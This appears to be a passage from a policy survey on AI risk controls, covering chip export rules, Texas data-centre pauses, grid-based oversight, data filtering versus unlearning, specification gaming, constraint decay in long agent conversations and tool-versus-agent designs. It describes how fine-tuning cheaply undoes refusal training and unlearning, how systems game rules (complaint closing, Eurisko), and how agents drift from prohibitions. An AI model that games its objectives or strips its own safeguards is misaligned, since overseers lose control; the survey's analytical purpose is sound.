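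Beijing's restriction, by contrast, is meant to create a market for Chinese chips. James judged in August that these chips had already cornered that market and that the H200 had come too late for Nvidia. But both governments keep the main competitor out, so market share is a poor guide to how good the chips are or how many factories can make. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, complained that the latest American rule "sets everyone back in China", which suggests that domestic chips are not an adequate substitute. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for years that controls would strengthen Chinese rivals. If he is right, the controls will have caused only a delay, and Washington will be unable to reimpose them once Chinese factories can meet the demand.

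### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Export controls on chips do not stop a company from using chips that stay abroad. Between 2023 and 2026, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they apparently could rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand fell in China and rose in neighboring countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, buying far more than their economies would suggest. Some of those chips probably went on to China, but many served Chinese customers from the countries that had imported them. The threat that worried Washington had shifted to those countries while the export ban stayed in force.

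A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses both routes. It is meant to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026). Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for chips going to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. It covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

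The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). By MIRI's earlier figures for small clusters, 750 H100s would take about 16 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and about two months to match the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. The rule adds up the chips in data centres that share work or resources, but apparently not those in unconnected ones, so a company might rent just under the limit at several separate sites. It would struggle to train one very large model that way, but it could run finished models or many smaller experiments.

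The rule may not last in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. The bureau had also asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, but it now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited the practice. Companies could use that history to challenge the rule in court, and China has promised countermeasures.

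There is less evidence about smuggling. American officials have claimed that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI trained models on banned Blackwell chips. The Indian Express article *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models which suggest training on Blackwell hardware. Such patterns could show what type of chip a developer used, but not where the chip was. A model trained on smuggled chips in China might therefore look the same as one trained on chips rented in Malaysia, which would not involve smuggling.

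### What the lag of open models can tell

If the controls work, Chinese models should fall behind American ones. A common proxy for this gap is how long open-weight models take to match the best model of any kind, since Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Epoch AI puts this lag at about three months between 2023 and 2025, and at four months since January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has separately estimated the lag for cyber capabilities only.

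Neither estimate isolates the effect of the controls. Open-weight models are not the same group as Chinese models, because American companies also publish weights and Chinese companies keep some models closed. The controls were in force throughout the period Epoch AI studied, so there is no earlier lag to compare with. Followers can shorten their lag by training on a leader's outputs or by renting chips abroad. Leaders can also make the lag look shorter by waiting longer to release their best models. A rise from three months to four could therefore reflect tighter supply, faster progress by the leaders or a change in which companies publish which models. The cyber estimate covers only one area of skill, and a model may lag by a different amount in others.

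The lag could also fail to reflect the controls' main effect. A company short of chips might still train one excellent model by devoting most of its supply to it, but then be unable to serve many customers or run many AI researchers at once. If the lag is only four months, the controls offer little protection against a single dangerous model. The threat from large numbers of AI agents depends on how many copies Chinese companies can run, which a comparison of test scores does not measure.

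### Electricity and the queue in Texas

Electricity is much less concentrated than chips, but a large AI site needs an enormous amount of it in one place. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, by September, which Epoch AI converts to 618 megawatts. If the last two are the same size, the whole campus will draw about 824 megawatts, nearly 1 per cent of the Texas grid's record demand.

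Forecasts of future demand are far less certain. In August 2026 ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, had requests to connect 474 gigawatts of load, more than five times its record peak demand of a little over 90. About 90 per cent of the requests were for data centres. Developers often request connections in several places and build in only one, and the state's chief utility regulator said in June that much of the requested load would never be built. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* gives the result of ERCOT's first attempt to sort the requests, in September.

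| ERCOT's provisional group | Projects | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier ("base load") | 204 | 66.4 |
| Second tier ("studied load") | 158 | 127.9 |
| Excluded from the first study | 373 | 302.2 |

The groups add up to slightly more than the August total. The top tier alone would raise peak demand by almost three quarters. Figures like the 66 gigawatts are a better starting point for arguing that electricity will stop AI from growing, since most of the 474 gigawatts may never have been a serious plan.

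### What the Texas pause covered

On 3 August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the state's utility commission to audit new data centres and not to connect any until the audit was finished. He did this to protect residents, the grid and water supplies, not for AI safety. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) lists what developers had to disclose, including their financing, owners, water use and expected power demand. On the same day ERCOT postponed its first joint study of large connections and stopped approving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to start service.

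Texas's pause on data centre approvals could delay about 300 large data centres, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). Many others did not face delays because the order excluded smaller sites and places outside ERCOT's territory, such as El Paso. According to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, it also exempted projects that bring their own power, because they do not need the grid.

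The state partly closed that last gap on 21 September, when Abbott told its environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres until the audit was complete. A site that burns gas for its own electricity still needs an air permit, so the second pause could stop projects that the first had not covered. In October two campaign groups found that the agency had still cleared some permits early in the pause, including preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant to supply data centres. The agency suspended the permits and switched off its automated filing system.

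Regulators were loosening other rules at the same time. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that the utility commission dropped a non-refundable connection fee it had proposed in March and gave developers longer to start drawing power. These rules were permanent, while the pauses were temporary orders, so the loosening may matter for longer.

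Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed stricter laws. Less than two weeks later, Abbott's office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information about effects on communities, and by 16 November the agency was issuing permits again. The first appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data centre. The grid pause was a separate order, and as of 28 November, according to National Law Review, there was no public sign that anyone had lifted it. ERCOT's two reports on the audit were due by 10 December, and the commission planned to discuss them on 17 December. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January.

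Many news outlets reported that Texas had ended its freeze, but the order affecting most projects in the queue apparently still stood. For now, a developer with its own power plant can get a permit and build, while one that depends on the grid operator, ERCOT, has to wait. A shortage that appears to slow everyone can therefore give the richest companies an advantage.

### Where the demand goes

Kern finds that the Texas projects going ahead tend to have a customer and their own power. Chevron, for example, is developing a plant to supply Microsoft without a grid connection. This does not prove that the pause led any developer to avoid the grid, because the queue was already long and developers may have chosen private power before August to avoid it. The pause does make private power more attractive, but private generation requires equipment, fuel and permits, so it is unlikely to replace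 every blocked connection.

Developers can also build elsewhere, but other places have begun restricting data centres too. In July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centres, according to KSL's *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit*. In September, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. A pause in one state mostly moves construction to its neighbours, but if many states impose one, the remaining sites become more expensive and some projects may move abroad or never start.

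A company can get around a limit on electricity without moving if it uses more efficient chips. With a fixed supply of 600 megawatts, it can double its compute by switching to chips that do twice as many operations for the same electricity. A limit on power therefore restricts compute less as chips improve, much as a cap on training compute restricts AI development less as training methods improve. A country that can't get the newest chips because of export controls can partly compensate by running more of the older ones, but only if it has electricity to spare.

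### Power supply as a safety lever

Some people concerned about AI catastrophes want to use this dependence on electricity deliberately. A software safeguard can fail because a capable system manipulates the software around it. The same system would still need electricity, cooling and people to keep a data centre running, and officials could control those by other means. Under this proposal, governments would use the grid in several ways:

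- Before connecting a large site, the operator would have to disclose who owns it, who its main customers are and whether they will train or run the most advanced models there.
- Independent auditors would check those answers, and faster connections or more reliable service would depend on the result.
- Operators would report later changes, such as new chips or a new type of customer.
- In an emergency, officials could cut power to a particular site under rules written in advance, and staff could shut it down by hand.

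Some controls on large electricity users already exist for other reasons. Hydro-Québec, the public utility in Quebec, has a special tariff for cryptocurrency mining that lets it cut a customer's demand by 95 per cent at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. In Texas, a 2025 law makes large new users accept disconnection during a grid emergency. The Texas audit also suggests that companies are more likely to answer questions when their access to the grid depends on it. When the utility commission asked 377 data-centre companies about their power and water use, only 28 replied. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that ERCOT, the grid operator, received answers for 93 per cent of 465 projects once the state had made connection depend on cooperation. The two requests differed in content and in whom they covered, but a rise from 7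 to 93 per cent is hard to explain without the threat of refusal. Nobody asked those companies which models they would run, and they might resist that question more.

The proposal's supporters regard energy policy as an additional layer of AI safety, not a complete solution. They consider it useful where it fails for different reasons than other safeguards do. They say it would do little against systems that are small, hidden, abroad or spread over many sites. An operator could describe AI work as ordinary cloud computing. Emergency power cuts are crude because the same building may also serve hospitals, banks and telephone networks. Officials could abuse their authority to demand lists of customers or switch off opponents. A sudden shutdown might also destroy evidence of what a system had been doing.

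Private generation is the most serious of the acknowledged weaknesses. A site with its own gas turbines would keep running if officials cut its grid connection, and its developer could avoid the questions asked of those applying for one. Governments would have to extend the rules to backup generators, private power plants and perhaps fuel supplies. A policy like the August pause, which restricts only sites that use the grid, encourages developers to build sites that officials could not control through the grid.

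## Removing dangerous knowledge and behaviour in training

A shortage of chips or electricity weakens every model, regardless of its use. Developers can instead build a capable model that lacks one dangerous ability, such as knowing how to make a biological weapon. This would be especially valuable for open-weight models, because developers cannot monitor how people use them. Whether removing an ability eliminates the threat depends on whether the ability is really gone and how hard it is to restore.

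### What each method changes

In refusal training, the most familiar method, a developer takes a model that has already learned from a vast collection of text and trains it further on examples or human ratings until it declines dangerous requests. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of what it knows in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that further training typically adds a thin "wrapper" to abilities that hardly change. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, and EleutherAI's blog post of the same name argues that suppressing knowledge after a model has learned it is plausible only where people reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors.

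Unlearning also starts from a finished model, but it aims to remove the knowledge itself. In *circuit breaking*, one of the strongest methods, the developer adds small components to the model and trains them on harmful and harmless texts. The components preserve the model's internal activity on the harmless texts and scramble it on the harmful ones, so the model gives poor answers to dangerous questions even when it doesn't refuse. Nobody can tell whether a fact is gone simply by inspecting the weights, but the lost abilities usually return within a few hundred steps of further training, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still there.

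In data filtering, the developer removes texts on the dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns from them. The model still learns general science, how to read and how to reason, and it can learn the missing subject later. The developer must also decide in advance what is dangerous, since correcting a mistake could mean repeating an expensive training run.

### The *Deep Ignorance* experiments

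O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They used another model to list terms typical of texts about dangerous biology. About 92 per cent of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into the training data. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document. The full two-stage filter would add less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

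The result was hard to measure. O'Brien and colleagues used a public test of biology questions that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46 per cent, far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the unfiltered model scored only about 50 per cent. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, their models had to rate each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and they showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

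Filtering and circuit breaking failed in different places:

| Test | Filtered model | Unfiltered model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology | Scores below the unfiltered model | Scores slightly lower still |
| Further training on harmless text | Dangerous knowledge does not return | Protection soon fails |
| Further training on dangerous biology | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails more than ten times sooner |
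| Relevant text supplied with the question | Answers well | Mostly fails to answer |
| Further training and supplied text together | Protection fails | Protection fails |

Companies routinely adapt open-weight models to their own documents, so the result for harmless text means that someone with no interest in weapons could undo circuit breaking by accident.

Filtered models can still use information supplied with a question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with the help of another model, and the filtered models answered well when they were given the abstracts. An agent that can search the web might therefore find much of what its developer had removed. The researchers reply that a person could use the same search tool directly, so the model would add little. This is convincing for a fact that fits into one abstract, but less so for a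 task that requires somebody to understand and combine dozens of papers. That person needs help with reading and reasoning, which filtering does not remove.

Combining filtering with circuit breaking stopped the models from using supplied text, but no combination also withstood further training. The researchers also taught the models false biology, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. This brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

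In a University of Oxford announcement, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. The experiments support a weaker claim, because the longest attempts used 305 million tokens, about 0.06 per cent as many as the original training. Resisting that much training is a large improvement on earlier safeguards, but the experiments do not show what a more determined effort would achieve.

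### What it costs to restore the knowledge

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) gives a less encouraging answer for a different kind of model, trained on the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, what a mutation will do. The researchers trained versions with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some on all the available proteins and others on all except those from viruses.

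The filter worked better on larger models. The largest unfiltered models were much better than the smallest at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models made only 36 per cent of that gain (margin of error 13 to 60 per cent), but 99 per cent of the gain on other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 that found filtering had a larger effect on larger language models, up to 5 billion parameters. These results are some evidence against the concern that a capable model will work out whatever its developer leaves out.

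But further training restored the lost performance almost entirely. For the largest model, this took at most 24 exaFLOP (2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), or less than $80 of computing. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the original training took about 5,700 exaFLOP, so restoring the ability took less than 0.5 per cent as much. A cap on compute would not prevent this retraining. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require approval only for training runs at least about 400 times as large.

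The cost of restoring an ability rises with the size of the model. If it stayed proportional to the original training compute, it would reach up to about 140,000 dollars for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. That would deter most individuals but would be unlikely to deter a government. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates to more than a thousand times the scale of the experiment.

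Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars. They assume that the 10,000 steps of training would be enough to undo it, but *Deep Ignorance* reports that its models resisted that much training, so the true cost could be higher.

Neither price includes finding the right data or knowing how to use it. Most of the viral sequences are public, but the texts needed for other subjects might be secret or scattered, in which case a filter's effect would last longer. Filtering out some virus families also had little effect on how well the protein models handled the others. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the data or the models may also be necessary. They did not measure anyone's ability to cause harm, and they trained only one model for each combination of size and filter.

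Another approach is to concentrate dangerous knowledge in a small set of parameters during training and delete those parameters before release. The developer could keep a complete version for trusted users. Filtering can also allow selective access when the developer runs the model itself, because the developer could let vetted researchers connect the model to a database of sensitive biology.

Developers gain power by deciding who gets the complete version and what to filter. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, points out that the same filters can suppress any information their operators dislike. Someone who filters or alters a public dataset can also influence other companies' models without those companies knowing. If governments used these tools against political criticism, the threat would shift from terrorists misusing models to governments censoring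 citizens. The argument shows that such abuse is possible, but not how likely it is.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose a company rewards an AI system for closing customer complaints. The system could close 100 a day without reading them, 97 if it first sent each customer an automatic apology, or 40 if it solved the customers' problems. It closes complaints unread. When the company forbids this, the system starts sending apologies. The rule has reduced its score by 3 per cent and done almost nothing for the customers. To make solving problems the best option, the company would have to block every other strategy that scores more than 40.

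Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, describes this as the problem of the *nearest unblocked strategy*. If a system searches for the best way to achieve a goal and people block its first choice, its next choice is likely to be very similar and may be just as bad. He expects the problem to recur when three conditions hold:

- The system chooses actions by their results, or searches for solutions in some comparable way.
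- There are too many possible actions for anyone to list all the bad ones.
- The system does not have a complete account of what people value.

Noughts and crosses does not meet the second condition, since a programmer can check every square, but chemistry does. If a system told to make people happy gives them heroin, and its designers forbid heroin, some other substance will probably have much the same effect. A rule that covered every strategy a weaker system could think of can also fail later, because a more capable system can consider more strategies, and some of them may lie just outside the rule. Yudkowsky prefers to list what a system may do, so that unfamiliar strategies are forbidden by default.

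Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko provides an early example. It designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required each fleet to keep some ships in the rear as fuel tenders. Eurisko suggested using warships as the tenders, so that a moderately damaged ship at the front could swap places with a fresh one from the rear. The rules had always allowed such swaps, but players had used them only in desperation. The organisers made swapping slower from 1982. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing the fleet down. Sinking a ship looks very different from swapping it, but both dealt with the burden of damaged ships. "Nearest" therefore has to mean similar in effect, which makes the next strategy harder to predict. Wargames are especially prone to loopholes because their rules are explicit and only winning matters.

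Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, asks whether a system could learn what its rules have in common. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, so its owner forbids it to break white vases. The robot then breaks a blue one, and the owner keeps adding rules, one colour at a time. It would be much better if the robot inferred from the first few rules that it should not break any vases. Armstrong hopes that a system given enough varied examples could infer rules that nobody had written down, but he leaves open whether this is possible and whether the system might learn to manipulate people instead.

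There is some reason for optimism, because neural networks often generalize well to examples they have not seen. A child scolded for breaking a white vase understands that blue vases are off limits too. A network may learn the same lesson, since "do not break vases" is a simpler rule than one with an exception for every unmentioned colour. But the simplest rule is not always the intended one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" is simpler than a full description of what they want. Today's language models learn from human writing, so they probably understand what people mean by a rule better than a robot that knows only vases. This makes them more likely to follow the intention, but does not guarantee it.

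A model's user can also search for an unblocked strategy. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests, but a determined user can keep looking for one it does not cover. Data filtering removes the knowledge needed to answer any of those requests, so rephrasing them achieves less. The user then has to supply the knowledge or retrain the model.

### Prohibitions in long conversations

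Companies often give a trained model additional written instructions, such as telling a customer-service agent never to reveal a password. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested whether models still follow such instructions after many exchanges. The study covered 12 models and 4,416 simulated conversations in which the model helped investigate a computer fault. Early on, the model read a policy with three requirements and five prohibitions, all about the format of its answers. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a long summary, and a program checked it against the eight rules.

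The main result comes from Mistral Large 3. The table shows the percentage of its summaries that followed each rule, with 30 conversations for each length.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Begin with a status label | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| End with an audit label | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| No bullet points | 73 | 33 | 20 |
| No code blocks | 100 | 77 | 53 |
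| No headings | 100 | 93 | 87 |
| No first person | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Never use the word "however" | 100 | 97 | 100 |

By turn 16 the model was using bullet points in two summaries out of three, although nobody had relaxed the rule against them or tried to get round it. An operator who checked only for the required labels would think the policy was still working.

The pattern is less general than the paper's title suggests. Gamage recorded results for individual rules in only four models, none from OpenAI or Anthropic. Mistral's compliance with two of its five prohibitions hardly declined. Gemma 4 31B broke the rule against bullet points twice in 363 conversations and followed every other rule throughout. Models also failed to follow some requirements. Qwen 3.5 included the audit label in at most 47 per cent of its summaries at any conversation length.

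Gamage's explanation is that the policy receives less of the model's attention as other text accumulates. In a second set of conversations, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, and Mistral followed the bullet-point rule only 50 per cent of the time at turn 5. A third set, covering two other models, used descriptions of similar length that were unrelated to cloud operations. The results suggested that the content of the extra text mattered more than its length.

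Another possible explanation is that each time a model writes the incident number, it leaves an example to copy later, while avoiding a bullet point leaves nothing to copy. Once the model has used bullet points, it may copy those as well. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate these effects. The paper recommends repeating the prohibitions every few turns but does not test this in any of its three sets of conversations.

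The setting was highly artificial: the tools returned prepared answers, and from the sixth turn until the summary the user only asked the model to continue. Formatting rules are easy to check, but breaking them harms nobody and safety training does not reinforce them, so a model might follow a ban on revealing passwords for much longer. Gamage did not test any real security rule. The study is therefore weak evidence about how such rules would hold up in long conversations, but it is a good reason to test them there.

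### Safety instructions in groups of agents

A constraint might also improve one kind of behaviour while worsening another that nobody is measuring. Fukui (2026) claims to have found this in groups of AI agents, in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (iatrogenesis is harm caused by medical treatment). Fukui is a forensic psychiatrist who has treated sex offenders, some of whom learn to express remorse without changing how they act. He wanted to know whether safety instructions could have a similar effect on AI systems.

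Each simulation put ten agents in a fictional residential facility, where an authority figure subjected them to increasing coercion over 15 turns. Some or all of the agents were told in English to refuse harmful activities and protect vulnerable people. A program then searched their messages and counted sexual content, protective language and "inner monologue", meaning text in brackets or asterisks that represents private thoughts. Fukui's index of *collective pathology* adds the scores for monologue and sexual content and subtracts the score for protective language.

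The first study consisted of 150 simulations in English and Japanese. Giving the instruction to all ten agents instead of none lowered the index by 1.8 standard deviations in English but raised it by 0.8 in Japanese. About 89 per cent of the protective language in Japanese appealed to group harmony, compared with 41 per cent in English. The Japanese share was the same without the instruction, so the instruction did not cause these appeals. Fukui suggests that calls for everyone to support each other let the coercion continue, whereas English-speaking agents more often defended a particular person.

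The second study ran 1,174 simulations in 16 languages. In eight languages, the instruction reduced collective pathology. In the other eight it had no significant effect overall, although some of them, including Dutch and Italian, showed clear increases. The difference between the two groups came entirely from inner monologue. The instruction affected sexual content and protective language in much the same way in both. Agents in some languages may have written more thoughts in brackets, which would not show that they treated each other worse.

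Fukui also reports that the instruction increased "dissociation", a gap between what agents say and what they do, in 15 of the 16 languages. This index adds monologue to protective language and subtracts sexual content. It would therefore rise if the instruction worked as intended, making agents speak up for victims and avoid sexual content, so an increase could reflect either a hidden problem or a success.

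In a third study, Fukui tried to counteract the pressure to conform by telling some agents to think and act as individuals. By his measures, those agents became the main source of both pathology and dissociation. A fourth study repeated the comparison of English and Japanese with three families of models. The improvement in English appeared in all three, but the reversal in Japanese depended on the model.

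The evidence that safety instructions displaced harm into group behaviour is weak. The agents were acting out a scripted story, and the program counted keywords regardless of their meaning. A language model translated the materials, and no native speakers reviewed the translations. The first study, which produced the reversal, was exploratory, although the abstract describes all four as preregistered. Fukui tested an instruction in a prompt, so the results are little evidence about safety training that changes a model's weights. The reversal in Japanese still gives developers a reason to check safety instructions in every language they support, and in groups if they plan to run agents together.

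## Designs without goals, memory or hidden reasoning

A model trained on filtered data can still do almost everything except what the missing texts would have taught. Other proposals restrict the model's design instead of its knowledge. A program that only answers questions cannot switch off a power station, and one that forgets every conversation cannot work on the same plot for a year. These limits apply to the model by itself, but people rarely use one that way.

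### Tools that answer but do not act

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished *tools* from *agents*. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure, but a tool then explains the calculation to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to decide. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive anyone, because it is not trying to bring anything about.

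This design prevents an AI system from pursuing a slightly wrong goal and resisting correction. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if people launched an all-powerful agent, even after 100 brilliant experts had checked the argument for its safety. He thought a tool would be far safer and still extremely useful, partly because people could use it to study how to make agents safe.

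But only one step separates the two designs. Karnofsky thought that the calculation is a separate step in nearly all software, and where it is, a programmer can follow it with either an explanation or an action. He considered the objection that teams racing for power would choose the action. He replied that people that reckless would not bother with theories of safe goals either, so the remedy is security measures that stop them from launching agents. This was a fair criticism of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), which was working on such theories. But it also implies that some other constraint is needed to keep people from turning a tool into an agent.

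The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, expects people to turn tool AIs, which only give advice, into agents that act, because agents are worth more to them. Users want tasks done, not just advice on how to do them. A person who carries out every action also becomes a bottleneck as the rest of the process speeds up. Suppose an AI system takes nine minutes to draw up a plan, and a person takes one minute to approve it and carry it out. Removing the person would save a tenth of the time. If the system becomes 100 times faster, the plan takes 5.4 seconds and the person still takes a minute, so removing the person would make the process about 12 times as fast. Requiring a person to approve and carry out each plan therefore slows the process by a larger factor as AI improves.

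Gwern also gives an example in which human involvement eventually made the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves, but by about 2007 players were increasingly winning because their human opponents made mistakes, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute or which experiment to run learns more from the same resources. An agent can also do anything a tool can by restricting itself to answers, so the best agent must be at least as capable as the best tool. This argument weakens Karnofsky's proposal less than the economic one does. Many of the choices Gwern lists, such as which part of a text to concentrate on, happen inside the computer and give the system no power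 over anything outside it. Language models also learned most of what they know by predicting fixed collections of text.

Tools can still do harm through the people who follow their advice. A summary might leave out a plan's main drawback, and users who trust the tool may not look for it. *Tools want to become agents* describes a further problem. If someone asks a tool for the best plan within their resources, the tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. The user can refuse, but that means rejecting the plan the tool ranked best.

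### From answers to actions

Turning a question-answering model into part of an agent takes little more than a loop. Alenezi (2026), in *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems*, outlines a general version:

1. Software gives the model a goal, a record of what has happened so far and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line.
2. The model answers with a proposed next step.
3. The software checks the proposal against its rules and carries it out.
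4. It adds the result to the record and asks again, until the task is complete or the software reaches its limit on the number of steps.

Every call to the model is still a question followed by an answer, and the model itself doesn't have to change. Alenezi stresses that the surrounding software carries out the actions, so a company can conveniently set rules and keep records there. But whoever runs that software also decides whether the model remains a tool. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can write that software at home. A company that serves its model over the internet could look for signs that a program is asking the questions, but many of its ordinary customers use programs too.

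### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, the chair of the *International AI Safety Report*, and twelve co-authors proposed a more ambitious tool, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). In their analysis, a dangerous agent combines intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but minimize its goals and its ability to act.

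The Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that might explain the available data, and an inference machine would use those theories to answer questions. Both would attach probabilities to their results. Ordinary language models learn to imitate human writing and then to satisfy human raters, so they may pick up human goals or learn to flatter. The Scientist AI would treat a sentence only as evidence that somebody wrote it. If a doctor asked about a new drug, it would estimate the probability that the drug is safe rather than predict what the manufacturer would say. Its training would never reward an answer for its effects on the world, which removes the usual reason to expect manipulation.

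The loop described above would work with this system too. Software could query the system for the probability that each of a thousand possible actions would raise a company's share price, carry out the highest-scoring action and repeat. The combination would be an agent with a goal even if every answer were honest.

In *AI Scientists* (2023), an essay about an earlier version of the design, Bengio acknowledged that it would not solve the political problem of getting people, organisations and countries to keep to the guidelines. In case people build agents despite the risks, the 2025 paper proposes using the Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause harm, and software would block the action if the probability was too high. The Scientist AI would then be part of a system that acts, although it would veto actions instead of choosing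 them.

The 2025 paper is a research plan, so nobody yet knows how much performance the design would sacrifice. According to the paper, the probabilities should become more accurate with more computing power, which would at least make the guardrail stronger as hardware improves. A company that used the guardrail would have to run an extra calculation before every action, while one that used no agents at all would work more slowly, as Gwern describes.

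Tools could also make a later threat worse. According to *LLMs as a planning overhang*, language models that plan but do not act would let agents plan well as soon as somebody built them. The post considers whether people should therefore speed up research on agents and slow down planners, so that the first agents arrive while planning is still poor. This would make the first threat weaker but give up whatever time the restriction gained. The argument is much weaker now that companies routinely run language models as agents, because planning and acting are improving together.

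### What a model can work out in one pass

The architecture of current language models also limits hidden reasoning, although nobody designed it for safety. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers and then produces one token. Each layer can do many calculations at once, but the next layer needs its results. The number of layers therefore limits how many calculations can follow one another in a single pass. If working out a harmful plan takes more sequential steps than that, the model cannot do it internally in one pass.

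William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that any problem a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of components. Tracking where five numbered cups end up after a long list of swaps lies outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ is smaller than another class, NC¹, which allows circuits to become slowly deeper as the input grows. Most computer scientists believe that it is smaller, but nobody has proved it.

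*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng et al., 2023) gives a similar result for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. Under the same assumption about TC⁰ and NC¹, a fixed-depth model that answers directly would have to grow faster than any power of the problem's length to solve these problems.

The difficulty disappears if the model writes down intermediate results. It can write the new order of the cups after each swap, so that the next pass has to handle only one more swap. Feng and colleagues proved that a model of constant size can then solve their arithmetic problems at any length. In experiments, their models failed to give the answers directly but learned to reach them step by step. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that, for a slightly generalised transformer, a number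 of steps proportional to the length of the list is enough for the cups. They also showed that if the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of the length.

These theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they do not show that a particular model must fail at a particular task. The cup problem has a shortcut. A model can combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, all at the same time, and then combine the results in pairs. Each round halves the list. As far as anyone knows, following an arbitrary computer program line by line has no such shortcut and takes one round per step.

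| Rounds that fit into one pass | Cup swaps the model could combine | Steps of a problem with no shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | 40 |

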